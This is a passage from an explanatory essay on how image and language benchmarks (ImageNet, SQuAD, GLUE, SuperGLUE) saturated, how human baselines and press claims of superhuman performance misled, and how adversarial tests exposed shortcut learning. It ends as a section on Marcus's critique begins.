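Networks using Squeeze-and-Excitation, a component that lets a network emphasise its more useful internal signals, won the last ImageNet contest. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. On these tests, it chooses the category name that best fits each picture, without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. CoCa's scores in the table come from the same procedure, but its 91.0% record came after further training on ImageNet.

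Scores on ImageNet-A rose only from 1.8% to 9.4% between 2012 and 2017, while ImageNet accuracy rose by 26 points. ImageNet-A was too hard to register most of that progress, much as the top-5 score was becoming too easy. The Instagram network then scored 61% on ImageNet-A in 2018, and Noisy Student scored almost 84% a year later, while the best ImageNet score rose by about six points.

The comparison of ResNet-152 with CLIP is even starker. CLIP scores two points lower on ImageNet, so by that measure models had got slightly worse in six years. But it scores 72% on ObjectNet, compared with 29% for ResNet-152, and 77% on ImageNet-A, compared with 6%. The ObjectNet figures aren't exactly comparable, because the two teams scored the test somewhat differently, but the discrepancy is too small to explain a gap of about 40 points. OpenAI obtained 33% for ResNet-101, which is slightly weaker than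 the ResNet-152 that Barbu and colleagues put at 29%.

There are better reasons to discount some of the rise. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, which lowers the scores of similar networks and exaggerates the later gains. And when a network is trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, they may include some of the Flickr photographs in ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A. ObjectNet is less exposed to both problems, because workers took its photographs specifically for the test and no network was used to select them. PNASNet scored 82.9% on ImageNet and at least 40 points lower on ObjectNet, so its ObjectNet score can't have been much above 43%. Four years later, CoCa scored 82.7% on ObjectNet, about 40 points higher. The rise from AlexNet to PNASNet was probably smaller and took six years.

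The apparent stall after 2017 was therefore a product of the original ImageNet test. Networks kept improving, and did so faster than before on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The slowdown between 2015 and 2017 was real, because it also appears on ImageNetV2, where the best networks still had more than 25 points left to gain. It applied to networks trained on the contest's 1.2 million photographs, and much of the later acceleration came from training on more. DeiT, trained only on the contest's photographs, tripled the 2017 ImageNet-A score but remained far behind networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that design mattered, but they underestimated how much a much larger increase in data could help.

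### Where researchers test image recognition now

By 2022 models had little room left to improve on the harder tests as well. CoCa's 90.2% on ImageNet-A equals the estimated human score, and the top-1 record on ImageNet was close to whatever maximum its labels allow. Researchers have since turned to questions that require a system to reason about images or video. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still charts the old top-5 score for ImageNet, but its section on understanding images and video is about MVBench and Video-MMMU, which both use video.

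MVBench tests whether models understand motion and the order of events, which can't be judged from a single frame. Its best listed models score 74.1%, and the top fifteen are spread over 23 points, so the test still separates them easily. Video-MMMU uses 300 educational videos, averaging about eight minutes, to test whether a system can pick out details, grasp the concept and apply it to a new case. On the leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduces, the best score is 66%, compared with 74.4% for people. Watching the videos raised human experts' scores by 33 points and GPT-4o's by 16, the largest gain of any model. About a third of the models scored lower after watching.

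That leaderboard is an unreliable guide to the state of the art, though, because its entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5). OpenAI reported about 85% for GPT-5 in August 2025, well above the human baseline, so the apparent gap to humans reflects which models people submitted.

MMMU, a test of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures, is also nearly saturated, since the best models have reached or approached its human baseline. Yet models still find some much simpler visual tasks difficult. The best model in Stanford HAI's report read the time correctly on 50.1% of the analogue clocks in ClockBench, compared with 90.1% for people.

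## What happened after machines passed the human score on SQuAD?

In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly higher than people on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Matching the human score made these systems look better at reading than they were, whereas on ImageNet, scores near the ceiling had hidden progress.

### Questions with the answer in the text

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Each question is about one paragraph, and its answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in that paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity", so the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

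Systems get two scores. Exact match is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system gave. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". Not counting "the", the reference has four words, so P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The exact-match score is zero.

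To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each test question from other workers. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and scored it against the rest. On version 1.1, which companies later competed on, people scored 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1.

This method understates what people can do. The workers earned about 6 cents per question, at a recommended pace of 24 seconds each. Most of their mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words, as with the monsoon trough. A system could learn the preferred length of an answer from almost 88,000 training questions. It could also match any of at least three reference answers, while the person had as few as two to match because one of the three was their own. Some questions were vague. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018)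 cites a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others "Scottish Parliament building".

Combining several people's answers raises the human score a little. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) had three workers answer each of 1,000 SQuAD questions and took the majority answer, which scored 92.6% on F1. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test based on news articles, used a different method and put human F1 on SQuAD at only 80.7%.

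### Eighteen months to the human score

The table shows some of the leading systems, with scores from Stanford University's leaderboard. The first row is a simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built as a baseline and tested on version 1.0, where they found scores to be similar. Most of the others are ensembles, which combine the answers of several trained models.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
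|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Statistical baseline | 40.4% | 51.0% |
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM (Singapore Management University) | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks (Salesforce) | 71.6% | 80.4% |
| July 2017 | Interactive AoA Reader (HIT and iFLYTEK) | 77.8% | 85.3% |
| November 2017 | BiDAF with ELMo (Allen Institute) | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ (Microsoft) | 82.65% | 88.49% |
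| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+ (Alibaba) | 82.44% | 88.61% |
| | Human score | 82.30% | 91.22% |

Alibaba's system beat the human score by 13 questions out of 9,533, and Microsoft's by 33. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the chance error in each difference is about 53 questions. Both systems still trailed people by more than 2.5 points on F1. In late September 2018, a Microsoft system became the first on the leaderboard to beat the human F1 score. But machines had already passed the 80.7% human score reported in *NewsQA* by January 2017. The date of "human-level reading" could therefore move by 20 months, depending on the choice of human score and measure.

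SQuAD was not yet saturated in January 2018. By May 2019 the exact-match record had risen to 89.9% and the F1 record to 95.1%. The two records then leveled off, each gaining less than a point over the next two years.

### How companies and the press told it

Microsoft announced an AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a person". Alibaba's news site ran the headline *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, said in a Washington Post story carried by Valley News that machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy.

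Microsoft and Alibaba both claimed to be first. Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported Alibaba's claim, while Microsoft later described its own system as the first to reach parity. Microsoft's entry has the earlier date on the leaderboard, but its score became final a day after Alibaba's, according to Lee's *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test* (2018). Lee wrote "The robots are coming" after opening the story with a list of chess, Go and now reading.

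Researchers objected within days. Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, told The Verge that even elementary school reading exercises are harder, because they include questions about why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told Full Fact that the human evaluation was meant to check the dataset's quality, not to measure people's abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, tweeted that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages, not that they understood them, as quoted by The Next Web.

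The test's name probably made the misreading easier. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a post on her blog aiguide, Melanie Mitchell calls a label such as "reading comprehension" a "wishful mnemonic" because it names the ability the test's creators hope to measure.

Enthusiasts and sceptics disagreed about what the systems could do, but neither side treated the score as a sign that progress was ending. The exact-match record gave some evidence of a slowdown. It rose by 11 points between August and November 2016, then took 14 months to rise another 11. But people were comparing the systems with the human score, so they noticed that the machines had passed it and overlooked the slowdown.

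### One added sentence

Half a year before the announcements, Jia and Liang had shown how easily SQuAD systems could go wrong. They gave paragraphs an extra final sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

One of Jia and Liang's examples uses a paragraph about the quarterback Peyton Manning. The previous record for the oldest quarterback in a Super Bowl, according to the paragraph, belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

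They produced such sentences in four steps:

1. A program changed the question so that it was about something else, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It chose a false answer of the same broad type as the correct one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
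3. About 50 grammatical rules combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each corrected the sentence, and three others removed any versions that were ungrammatical or that contradicted the right answer.

The procedure then tried every remaining version on the system under attack and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

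Jia and Liang developed the attack using four systems, then ran it on twelve others. Across 1,000 questions, the average F1 score of all sixteen fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, mostly because the procedure used up to five versions of each paragraph and counted the worst result, which gave groups of workers up to five chances to slip up. When Jia and Liang instead added one randomly chosen approved sentence, people scored 89.2%, about three points below their original score, while the systems averaged 46.6%, a drop of about 29 points.

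When one of the four main systems switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was 27.3%. The systems were also misled less often when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Much of its success evidently came from finding the sentence that shared the most words with the question, then picking a phrase of the right type. This shortcut works in an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph because usually only one sentence fits. Even the 2016 baseline, which relied heavily on matching words, found the right sentence 79% of the time.

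In another version of the attack, a search procedure put together ten words that didn't have to be grammatical or make sense. This reduced the average score of the four main systems to 6.7%. The test was less realistic because the search had to query each system many times to find its weaknesses.

Higher scores on SQuAD brought surprisingly little protection against the attacks. The Dynamic Chunk Reader, a system from IBM, scored 69.3% on the unaltered questions and 37.8% under the main attack. Microsoft's ReasoNet ensemble, the best system on the unaltered questions, scored 81.1% on those and 39.4% under the same attack, so its lead of nearly 12 points shrank to less than two. Both versions of the Mnemonic Reader did better, scoring over 46% under attack, which Jia and Liang tentatively attributed to a component that links distant parts of a paragraph.

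Retraining BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences helped mainly against the same kind of attack. Its score under that attack doubled from 35% to 70%. When Jia and Liang put the extra sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject false answers it had seen in training, such as Jeff Dean.

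The experiment dates from July 2017, so it can't show how the record-setting systems of January 2018 would have done. But Microsoft's system made at least one similar mistake. When asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, it answered Josh Norman instead of Kurt Coleman because it mishandled the word "most" (O'Brien, 2018, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*).

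### SQuAD 2.0: questions without an answer

The shortcut works only if the paragraph contains an answer, and in SQuAD 1.1 it always did. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 questions that the paragraph didn't answer. A system now had to work out whether the text supported any answer and abstain if it didn't.

Crowd workers wrote the new questions to look like the old ones. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a system that looks for the name of a law near the word "treaty" will probably choose the Bald Eagle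 Protection Act.

The strongest of the three systems tested, DocumentQA with ELMo, had an F1 score of 85.8% on version 1.1. Retrained and tested on version 2.0, it scored 66.3%. People scored 91.2% on version 1.1 and 89.5% on version 2.0, so the gap widened from 5.4 points to 23.2.

Even the score of 66.3% overstates the system's ability, because nearly half of the test questions have no answer and a program that always abstained would score 48.9%. The system covered 43% of the distance from that score to the human one. On version 1.1, where random guessing scores about 4%, it covered 94% of the distance from guessing to the human score.

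Part of the wider gap comes from a better human baseline. This time workers had a minute per question, and the human answer was a majority vote among about five of them. But in Jia and Liang's experiment, a vote of three raised human F1 on the older questions by only 1.4 points, so the change in method can't explain much of the 18-point difference.

The difficulty came from the variety of the human-written unanswerable questions and their plausible wrong answers, rather than from unanswerability alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues also generated unanswerable questions automatically, by swapping names and numbers or substituting antonyms in existing questions. The same system scored 89.6% when trained and tested on those, compared with 67.6% on the human-written ones in the development set. The human-written questions remained difficult even after training on tens of thousands of similar examples.

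Alibaba's later result is the most direct evidence that the January 2018 announcements overstated what its system could do. That month, a single-model version of SLQA+ scored 87.0% on SQuAD 1.1. In August, Alibaba submitted a single model of the same name to version 2.0, and it scored 74.4%, 15 points below the human score.

### Ten months to the next human score

The new gap closed quickly. The best F1 score on the version 2.0 leaderboard rose from 66.3% at the end of May 2018 to 77.1% in mid-September. In November, BERT, which Google had trained on a large body of general text and then on SQuAD, reached 83.1%. Other teams built on BERT, and on 20 March 2019 an ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK became the first listed system to beat the human score on both measures. It scored 87.15% on exact match, compared with 86.83%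 for people, and 89.47% on F1, compared with 89.45% for people.

That lead was again tiny, only 28 questions on exact match and almost zero on F1. But a single model passed both human scores in July, and by September Google's ALBERT ensemble was almost three points ahead on each. These systems also beat a more careful human baseline than the one from January 2018. They still only had to pick a span from one paragraph or abstain, so Liang's comparison with school exercises applied to them too.

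Some of the 23-point rise came from adapting systems to the new test. The first systems were older designs modified so they could abstain, and teams closed nearly half of the gap before BERT arrived by building systems specifically for the task. The rest of the rise reflects a more general improvement, which showed only faintly in version 1.1 scores. A single BERT model beat the ELMo system by 6 points on version 1.1 and by 17 on version 2.0.

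Scores on SQuAD 2.0 then plateaued too. The F1 record was 93.0% in April 2020 and 93.2% in June 2021, and the leaderboard showed nothing higher three years later. Rajpurkar and colleagues had checked 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 did have an answer. If that rate holds for the whole test, the answer key is wrong for about 3.4% of all questions, which would put the ceiling near 96.6% before counting disputes over where an answer begins and ends.

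## What did SuperGLUE show once GLUE had no headroom left?

GLUE, a set of nine English-language tests released in April 2018, lost its headroom in fifteen months. Many of the same researchers then built a harder set, SuperGLUE, and several leading systems took both. By comparing each system's scores on the two sets, we can estimate how much progress GLUE no longer measured once its scores flattened.

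### Nine tasks and one average

A system that does well on SQuAD can pick answers out of Wikipedia, but it may be useless for anything else. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, wanted to reward systems that carry what they know about English from one task to another. They combined nine existing datasets, all of which require a judgement about one sentence or a pair:

- Two tasks use single sentences. Systems decide whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2).
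- Three are about similarity. Systems decide whether two news sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether two questions from the website Quora do (QQP), and how close two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5 (STS-B).
- Four are about inference. Systems decide whether one sentence implies another (MNLI and RTE), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI, adapted from SQuAD), and what a pronoun refers to (WNLI).

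Teams ran their systems on the test sentences and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored them. For four of the nine tasks, nobody had ever published the correct answers. The overall score is a plain average of the task scores, so WNLI, with 146 test sentences, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000. Some tasks use correlations or F1, so the overall score isn't a percentage of right answers. CoLA, for example, uses a correlation, on which guessing scores 0.

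### From 63.7 to 88.4

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) traces the rise in GLUE scores. The strongest early system that learned each task separately, with no pretraining beyond individual words, scored 63.7. A system built on ELMo scored 66.5, OpenAI's GPT 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. (*BERT* (2018) gives its leaderboard score as 80.5.) By early July 2019 a newer network, XLNet, had reached 88.4, 1.3 points above the human score.

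Pretraining accounts for most of this. Earlier systems learned nearly everything from the examples for one task. They started with a list of numbers for each word, derived from general text, but "board" had the same numbers in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing a board across a window. ELMo's numbers for a word depended on the words around it. GPT's developers trained a whole network on general text, reading from left to right, and then adapted it to each task. BERT learned by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides. None of this general training needs human labels, so developers can use enormous amounts of text, and the network has already learned a lot of English before it is trained on a new task.

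The benefit was greatest where examples were scarce. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, and accuracy on it rose from about 56%, close to chance, at GLUE's launch to 86.3% in July 2019. Later gains came partly from more training. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT had been "significantly undertrained" and that, with better training, it could match every model published since. The retrained model scored 88.5 on GLUE, 0.1 above XLNet, according to *UPB at SemEval-2020 Task 6* (2020), a paper on finding definitions in text.

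### How good was the human score?

The human score of 87.1 comes from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items.

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, and it probably was. On QQP, BERT had learned from 364,000 examples which questions the dataset treats as equivalent. The crowd workers had seen 20, and their F1 was more than 12 points lower. Nangia and Bowman admit that they couldn't write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. On CoLA, linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, compared with 66.4 for the crowd workers. On the items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points instead of 6.6.

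The number of examples mattered for machines too. When Nangia and Bowman adapted BERT with at most 500 examples per task, its average GLUE score dropped from 80.5 to 68.5. That was still higher than the 63.7 of the early system without pretraining, which used all the examples.

The date when machines overtook people on GLUE also depended on WNLI, a task of only 146 sentences about pronouns. In May 2019 the leading system, a variant of BERT, scored 83.9 overall but only 65.1 on WNLI, exactly what a program would get by always giving the more common answer. On the other eight tasks it averaged 86.2, slightly above the workers' 85.9. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training examples for WNLI, and by July the best score on it was 90.4. That rise adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, while the overall record rose by 4.5 points in the same weeks, so more than half of the final climb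 past the human score may have come from WNLI.

### Sentences that still fooled the systems

GLUE came with evidence that a high average score didn't mean full understanding. Wang and colleagues wrote a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 inference problems, each labelled with the feature of language it tests. One pair is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence implies the first, but not vice versa.

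The diagnostic score is a correlation, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. In mid-2019, when the best GLUE average was above the human average, systems scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set. Six language researchers who answered a sample of 100 problems averaged 0.80. Systems had improved on double negatives, but on some other features, such as sentences with "or", they scored at or below chance.

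In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found how systems could score well on MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, without working out what the sentences meant. They suspected that systems used a shortcut, answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever all the words of the second also appear in the first. The shortcut gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the first is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

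Models easily learn the shortcut from MNLI because it rarely fails there. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in which it gives the right answer and 261 in which it doesn't. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. Four systems trained on MNLI, including the smaller version of BERT, got nearly all the pairs right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT always answered that sentences like "The judge called the lawyer" imply "The lawyer called the judge".

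BERT could probably have done better on HANS. Other experiments had shown that it could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject from the object, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training examples. Adding sentences like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors. Bowman (2020) reported in a talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, that the larger version of BERT also relied on such shortcuts much less. HANS reveals a specific weakness in the systems of early 2019, but it doesn't show that the rise on GLUE was an illusion.

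### How the SuperGLUE tasks were chosen

Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks for SuperGLUE. A task had to be too hard for current systems but manageable for most college-educated English speakers, which ruled out medical notes and scientific papers. It also needed public training data and automatic scoring.

The SuperGLUE team received about 30 task proposals and rejected many for restrictive licences, complicated formats or too little headroom. It tested BERT and people on the rest, then dropped the tasks that were too easy for BERT or that people couldn't do without long training. Eight tasks remained, two of them from GLUE: RTE and a reworked version of the pronoun task, now called WSC.

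The new tasks included longer texts. In MultiRC, one paragraph is about Susan, who invites five friends to her birthday party. One says she is too sick to come, but all five turn up on the day. A system has to decide which of several answers to "Did Susan's sick friend recover?" are correct, though the recovery is only implied. COPA tests cause and effect, such as whether my body cast a shadow over the grass because the sun was rising or because somebody had cut the grass. In WiC, a system decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The other three new tasks are answering yes-or-no questions typed into Google (BoolQ), filling in a missing name in a news story (ReCoRD), and judging whether a writer is committed to a claim (CB).

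BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, or 71.5 with extra training on related datasets, while people scored 89.8. Always choosing the most common answer scored 47.1. On the pronoun task, BERT did slightly worse than that strategy, while people made no mistakes. Wang and colleagues wrote, "We believe these gaps will be challenging to close."

### Closing the gap in twenty months

SuperGLUE opened in May 2019, and by October models had closed most of the gap to the human score. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports scores of 84.6 for RoBERTa and 88.9 for Google's T5. T5, an 11-billion-parameter network that treats every task as turning one piece of text into another, closed 95% of the distance between 71.5 and the human score. Wang and colleagues had expected the last eight points on RTE to be especially difficult, but T5 gained about six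 of them.

The last point took more than a year. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's network passed the human score on 29 December 2020, with 89.9. DeBERTa stores a word's meaning and its position separately, which helps it learn, for example, that "deep" and "learning" are more closely connected when they are side by side. It had 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than T5, so the final gain didn't come from a bigger network. Endicott's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* credits Google with passing the human score first, because its T5 + Meena system scored 90.2 on 5 January 2021, a day before an ensemble of DeBERTa models reached 90.3. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier date refers to the single DeBERTa model.

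These leads over people were very small. DeBERTa's initial lead was 0.1 points on the SuperGLUE average, and one of the 146 test items in the pronoun task is worth 0.09. The human score is also imprecise. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that much of it rests on random samples of 100 test items, with each answer decided by the majority vote of five workers. With 100 questions, the human score of 89.0 on BoolQ has a chance error of about 3 points, which alone shifts the average by 0.4, nearly as much as the ensemble's lead of 0.5.

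*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that an average can also hide large differences between tasks. The DeBERTa ensemble beat people on three tasks and lost to them on five. Its overall lead came from MultiRC, where it was nine points ahead, and without that task people would have led by 0.7 points. On MultiRC, the human answers matched the full set of correct options for only 52% of questions, which is surprisingly low for a task about everyday subjects such as children's parties and news stories. The T5 researchers had already suspected that the scoring of MultiRC and ReCoRD favoured machines. Bowman suggested a more general explanation, that where people disagree about the right answer, a trained model may be better than any individual at predicting the most popular one.

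In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) put people back in first place by using other averages, such as the geometric mean, which penalises low scores more. But their averages also included two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the official score. On the eight official tasks alone, the geometric mean is 89.9 for DeBERTa and 89.1 for people, so switching to it widens DeBERTa's lead.

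SuperGLUE kept GLUE's diagnostic set but reduced the answer options from three to two. Bowman illustrates what the set tests with a pair of sentences: eating pizza with olives means eating olives, but eating pizza with friends doesn't mean eating friends. On a scale where perfect answers score 100, BERT with extra training got 38, T5 about 66, DeBERTa 67 and people 77. DeBERTa did much better than BERT but was still about ten points below people, when the official gap was zero. Systems also ranked differently on this set. An entry called PAI ALBERT scored 76, almost as high as people, although its official average was four points below DeBERTa's.

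Microsoft itself wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding.

### The same systems on both tests

The table shows leaderboard scores. Shavrina and Malykh copied the T5 and DeBERTa scores in May 2021, and He and colleagues give RoBERTa's SuperGLUE score. DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score is for the ensemble, and teams often adapted a system differently for each test, so each row compares closely related but not identical systems.

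| System | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| RoBERTa | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| T5 | 90.3 | 89.3 |
| DeBERTa | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| Human score | 87.1 | 89.8 |

RoBERTa scored above the human baseline on GLUE but five points below the human baseline on SuperGLUE. Anyone who followed only GLUE in the summer of 2019 would have thought machines had caught up with people and had little left to gain.

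The next table compares the gains. "Error" means 100 minus the score, which is only roughly the share of wrong answers because both averages mix different measures.

| Step | GLUE gain | SuperGLUE gain | SuperGLUE points per GLUE point | Fall in GLUE error | Fall in SuperGLUE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT to RoBERTa | 8.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 41% | 50% |
| RoBERTa to T5 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 16% | 31% |
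| T5 to DeBERTa | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5% | 9% |
| RoBERTa to DeBERTa | 2.3 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 20% | 37% |

From July 2019 to January 2021, the best GLUE score rose by only 2.3 points, after gaining 22 in the previous fifteen months. SuperGLUE scores rose about 2.5 times as much as GLUE scores over the same later period, and the SuperGLUE error rate fell by almost twice as large a percentage. Systems were clearly still improving, and by more than GLUE scores indicated.

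It is harder to say how much of the flattening GLUE itself caused. Each point gained on GLUE already corresponded to 2.0 points on SuperGLUE between BERT and RoBERTa, when GLUE scores were rising fast, and to 2.5 between RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The modest increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is therefore a better measure of how much progress the top of GLUE's scale concealed. In log-odds, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.1. The true increase may be larger, because the SuperGLUE team had picked tasks that BERT did badly on, which exaggerates the first ratio. Unattainable points on GLUE could explain why its error fell by a smaller share than SuperGLUE's. If faulty or ambiguous answers put 5 points out of reach, the rest of the GLUE error fell by 35% between RoBERTa and DeBERTa, about as much as the error on SuperGLUE. But SuperGLUE must have some unattainable points too, and nobody had measured how many either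 benchmark has.

SuperGLUE scores also levelled off, unlike scores on the harder image tests, which rose by 40 points or more while ImageNet accuracy barely moved. The SuperGLUE record rose by 17 points in the first five months and by 1.4 in the next fifteen. By then both GLUE and SuperGLUE had so little room left that neither could show whether progress in language had slowed during 2020. Bowman, who helped create both, told VentureBeat for its article *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect progress beyond the small margin remaining.

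Two sets of similar tasks also cannot settle how far systems had come in understanding language generally. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no fixed dataset could do that. They say that if GLUE and SuperGLUE really measured a general ability, their creators would have derived the tasks from a theory of that ability. Instead, the creators used what was available, and Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". This is a fair objection to the name "General Language Understanding Evaluation" and to calling a score of 90 "superhuman". It weakens the comparison above less, because that comparison requires only that the same kinds of systems got better at a second set of tasks that people find easy.

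In his 2020 talk, Bowman asked whether researchers were getting better at building models faster than at building hard tests. He doubted that anyone could soon repeat the GLUE approach of collecting existing datasets that were hard for machines. One alternative was a test with at least 100,000 items on which people score above 99%. A score of 99% on that many items has a chance error of 0.03 points, so the test could still separate nearly perfect systems. SuperGLUE's pronoun task has only 146 items, so a score of 96% on it has a chance error of 1.6 points. Bowman thought the larger test was feasible but slow, expensive and risky to build. In January 2021 he said that no successor to SuperGLUE was on the way, and attention shifted to different kinds of test, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

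## Who said progress had stalled, on what grounds, and were they right?

While scores on ImageNet, SQuAD and GLUE were levelling off, some researchers and journalists wrote that AI was nearing a plateau, a wall or another "AI winter", meaning a collapse of interest and funding. Few of them mentioned saturated scores, and some warned against reading much into such scores. Most pointed instead to the cost of further gains, systems that failed on anything unlike their training data, abilities nobody knew how to build, or disappointing products.

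Some of these writers claimed that the field had already slowed. More predicted that current methods would stop producing gains and that progress would then depend on new ones. That prediction can be right even while models are still setting records, and it would be supported if a new method later revived progress.

### Doubts about backpropagation

In September 2017, Geoffrey Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure that trains nearly every neural network. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said. When a network gives a wrong answer, backpropagation works backwards from the output, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. Hinton had co-written an influential paper on it in 1986, but he now thought big advances would probably need entirely new methods, according to the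 Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). Other scientists at a conference he attended said backpropagation still had a core role to play.

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, attributed Hinton's suspicion of backpropagation to its dependence on labelled data. Hinton later told Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, that the report of his remarks had left out the context. He said he had been discussing whether the brain uses backpropagation and did not mean that AI researchers should drop it.

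The writer and programmer James Somers took the doubt further two weeks later, in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). He argued that nearly every recent advance in AI came from deep learning, and that all of deep learning depended on backpropagation, an idea more than 30 years old. Faster computers had made it useful, and most of the work since had been tinkering. If researchers had already got nearly all they could out of backpropagation, AI might be heading for a plateau.

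Somers used examples and didn't cite any benchmark scores. In one, a captioning program described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. He also wrote that a two-year-old can learn to recognise a hot dog from a single example, while a network might need 40 million pictures. He described Hinton's proposed improvement, "capsules", which group artificial neurons in imitation of columns in the brain and are meant to help a network recognise objects from new angles. Capsules hadn't dramatically improved results, a shortfall Hinton called "just a temporary annoyance".

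Developers kept building better models with backpropagation, including BERT, T5, Noisy Student and CLIP, and capsules never replaced the standard designs. By November 2020, Hinton was saying that deep learning would be able to do everything, a remark quoted in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Backpropagation's age was poor evidence that it was exhausted, because researchers could still change the design of the networks and the data used to train them. The worry about labelled data held up better, since the language models that sharply raised GLUE scores learned mostly from unlabelled text.

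### Marcus's ten limits

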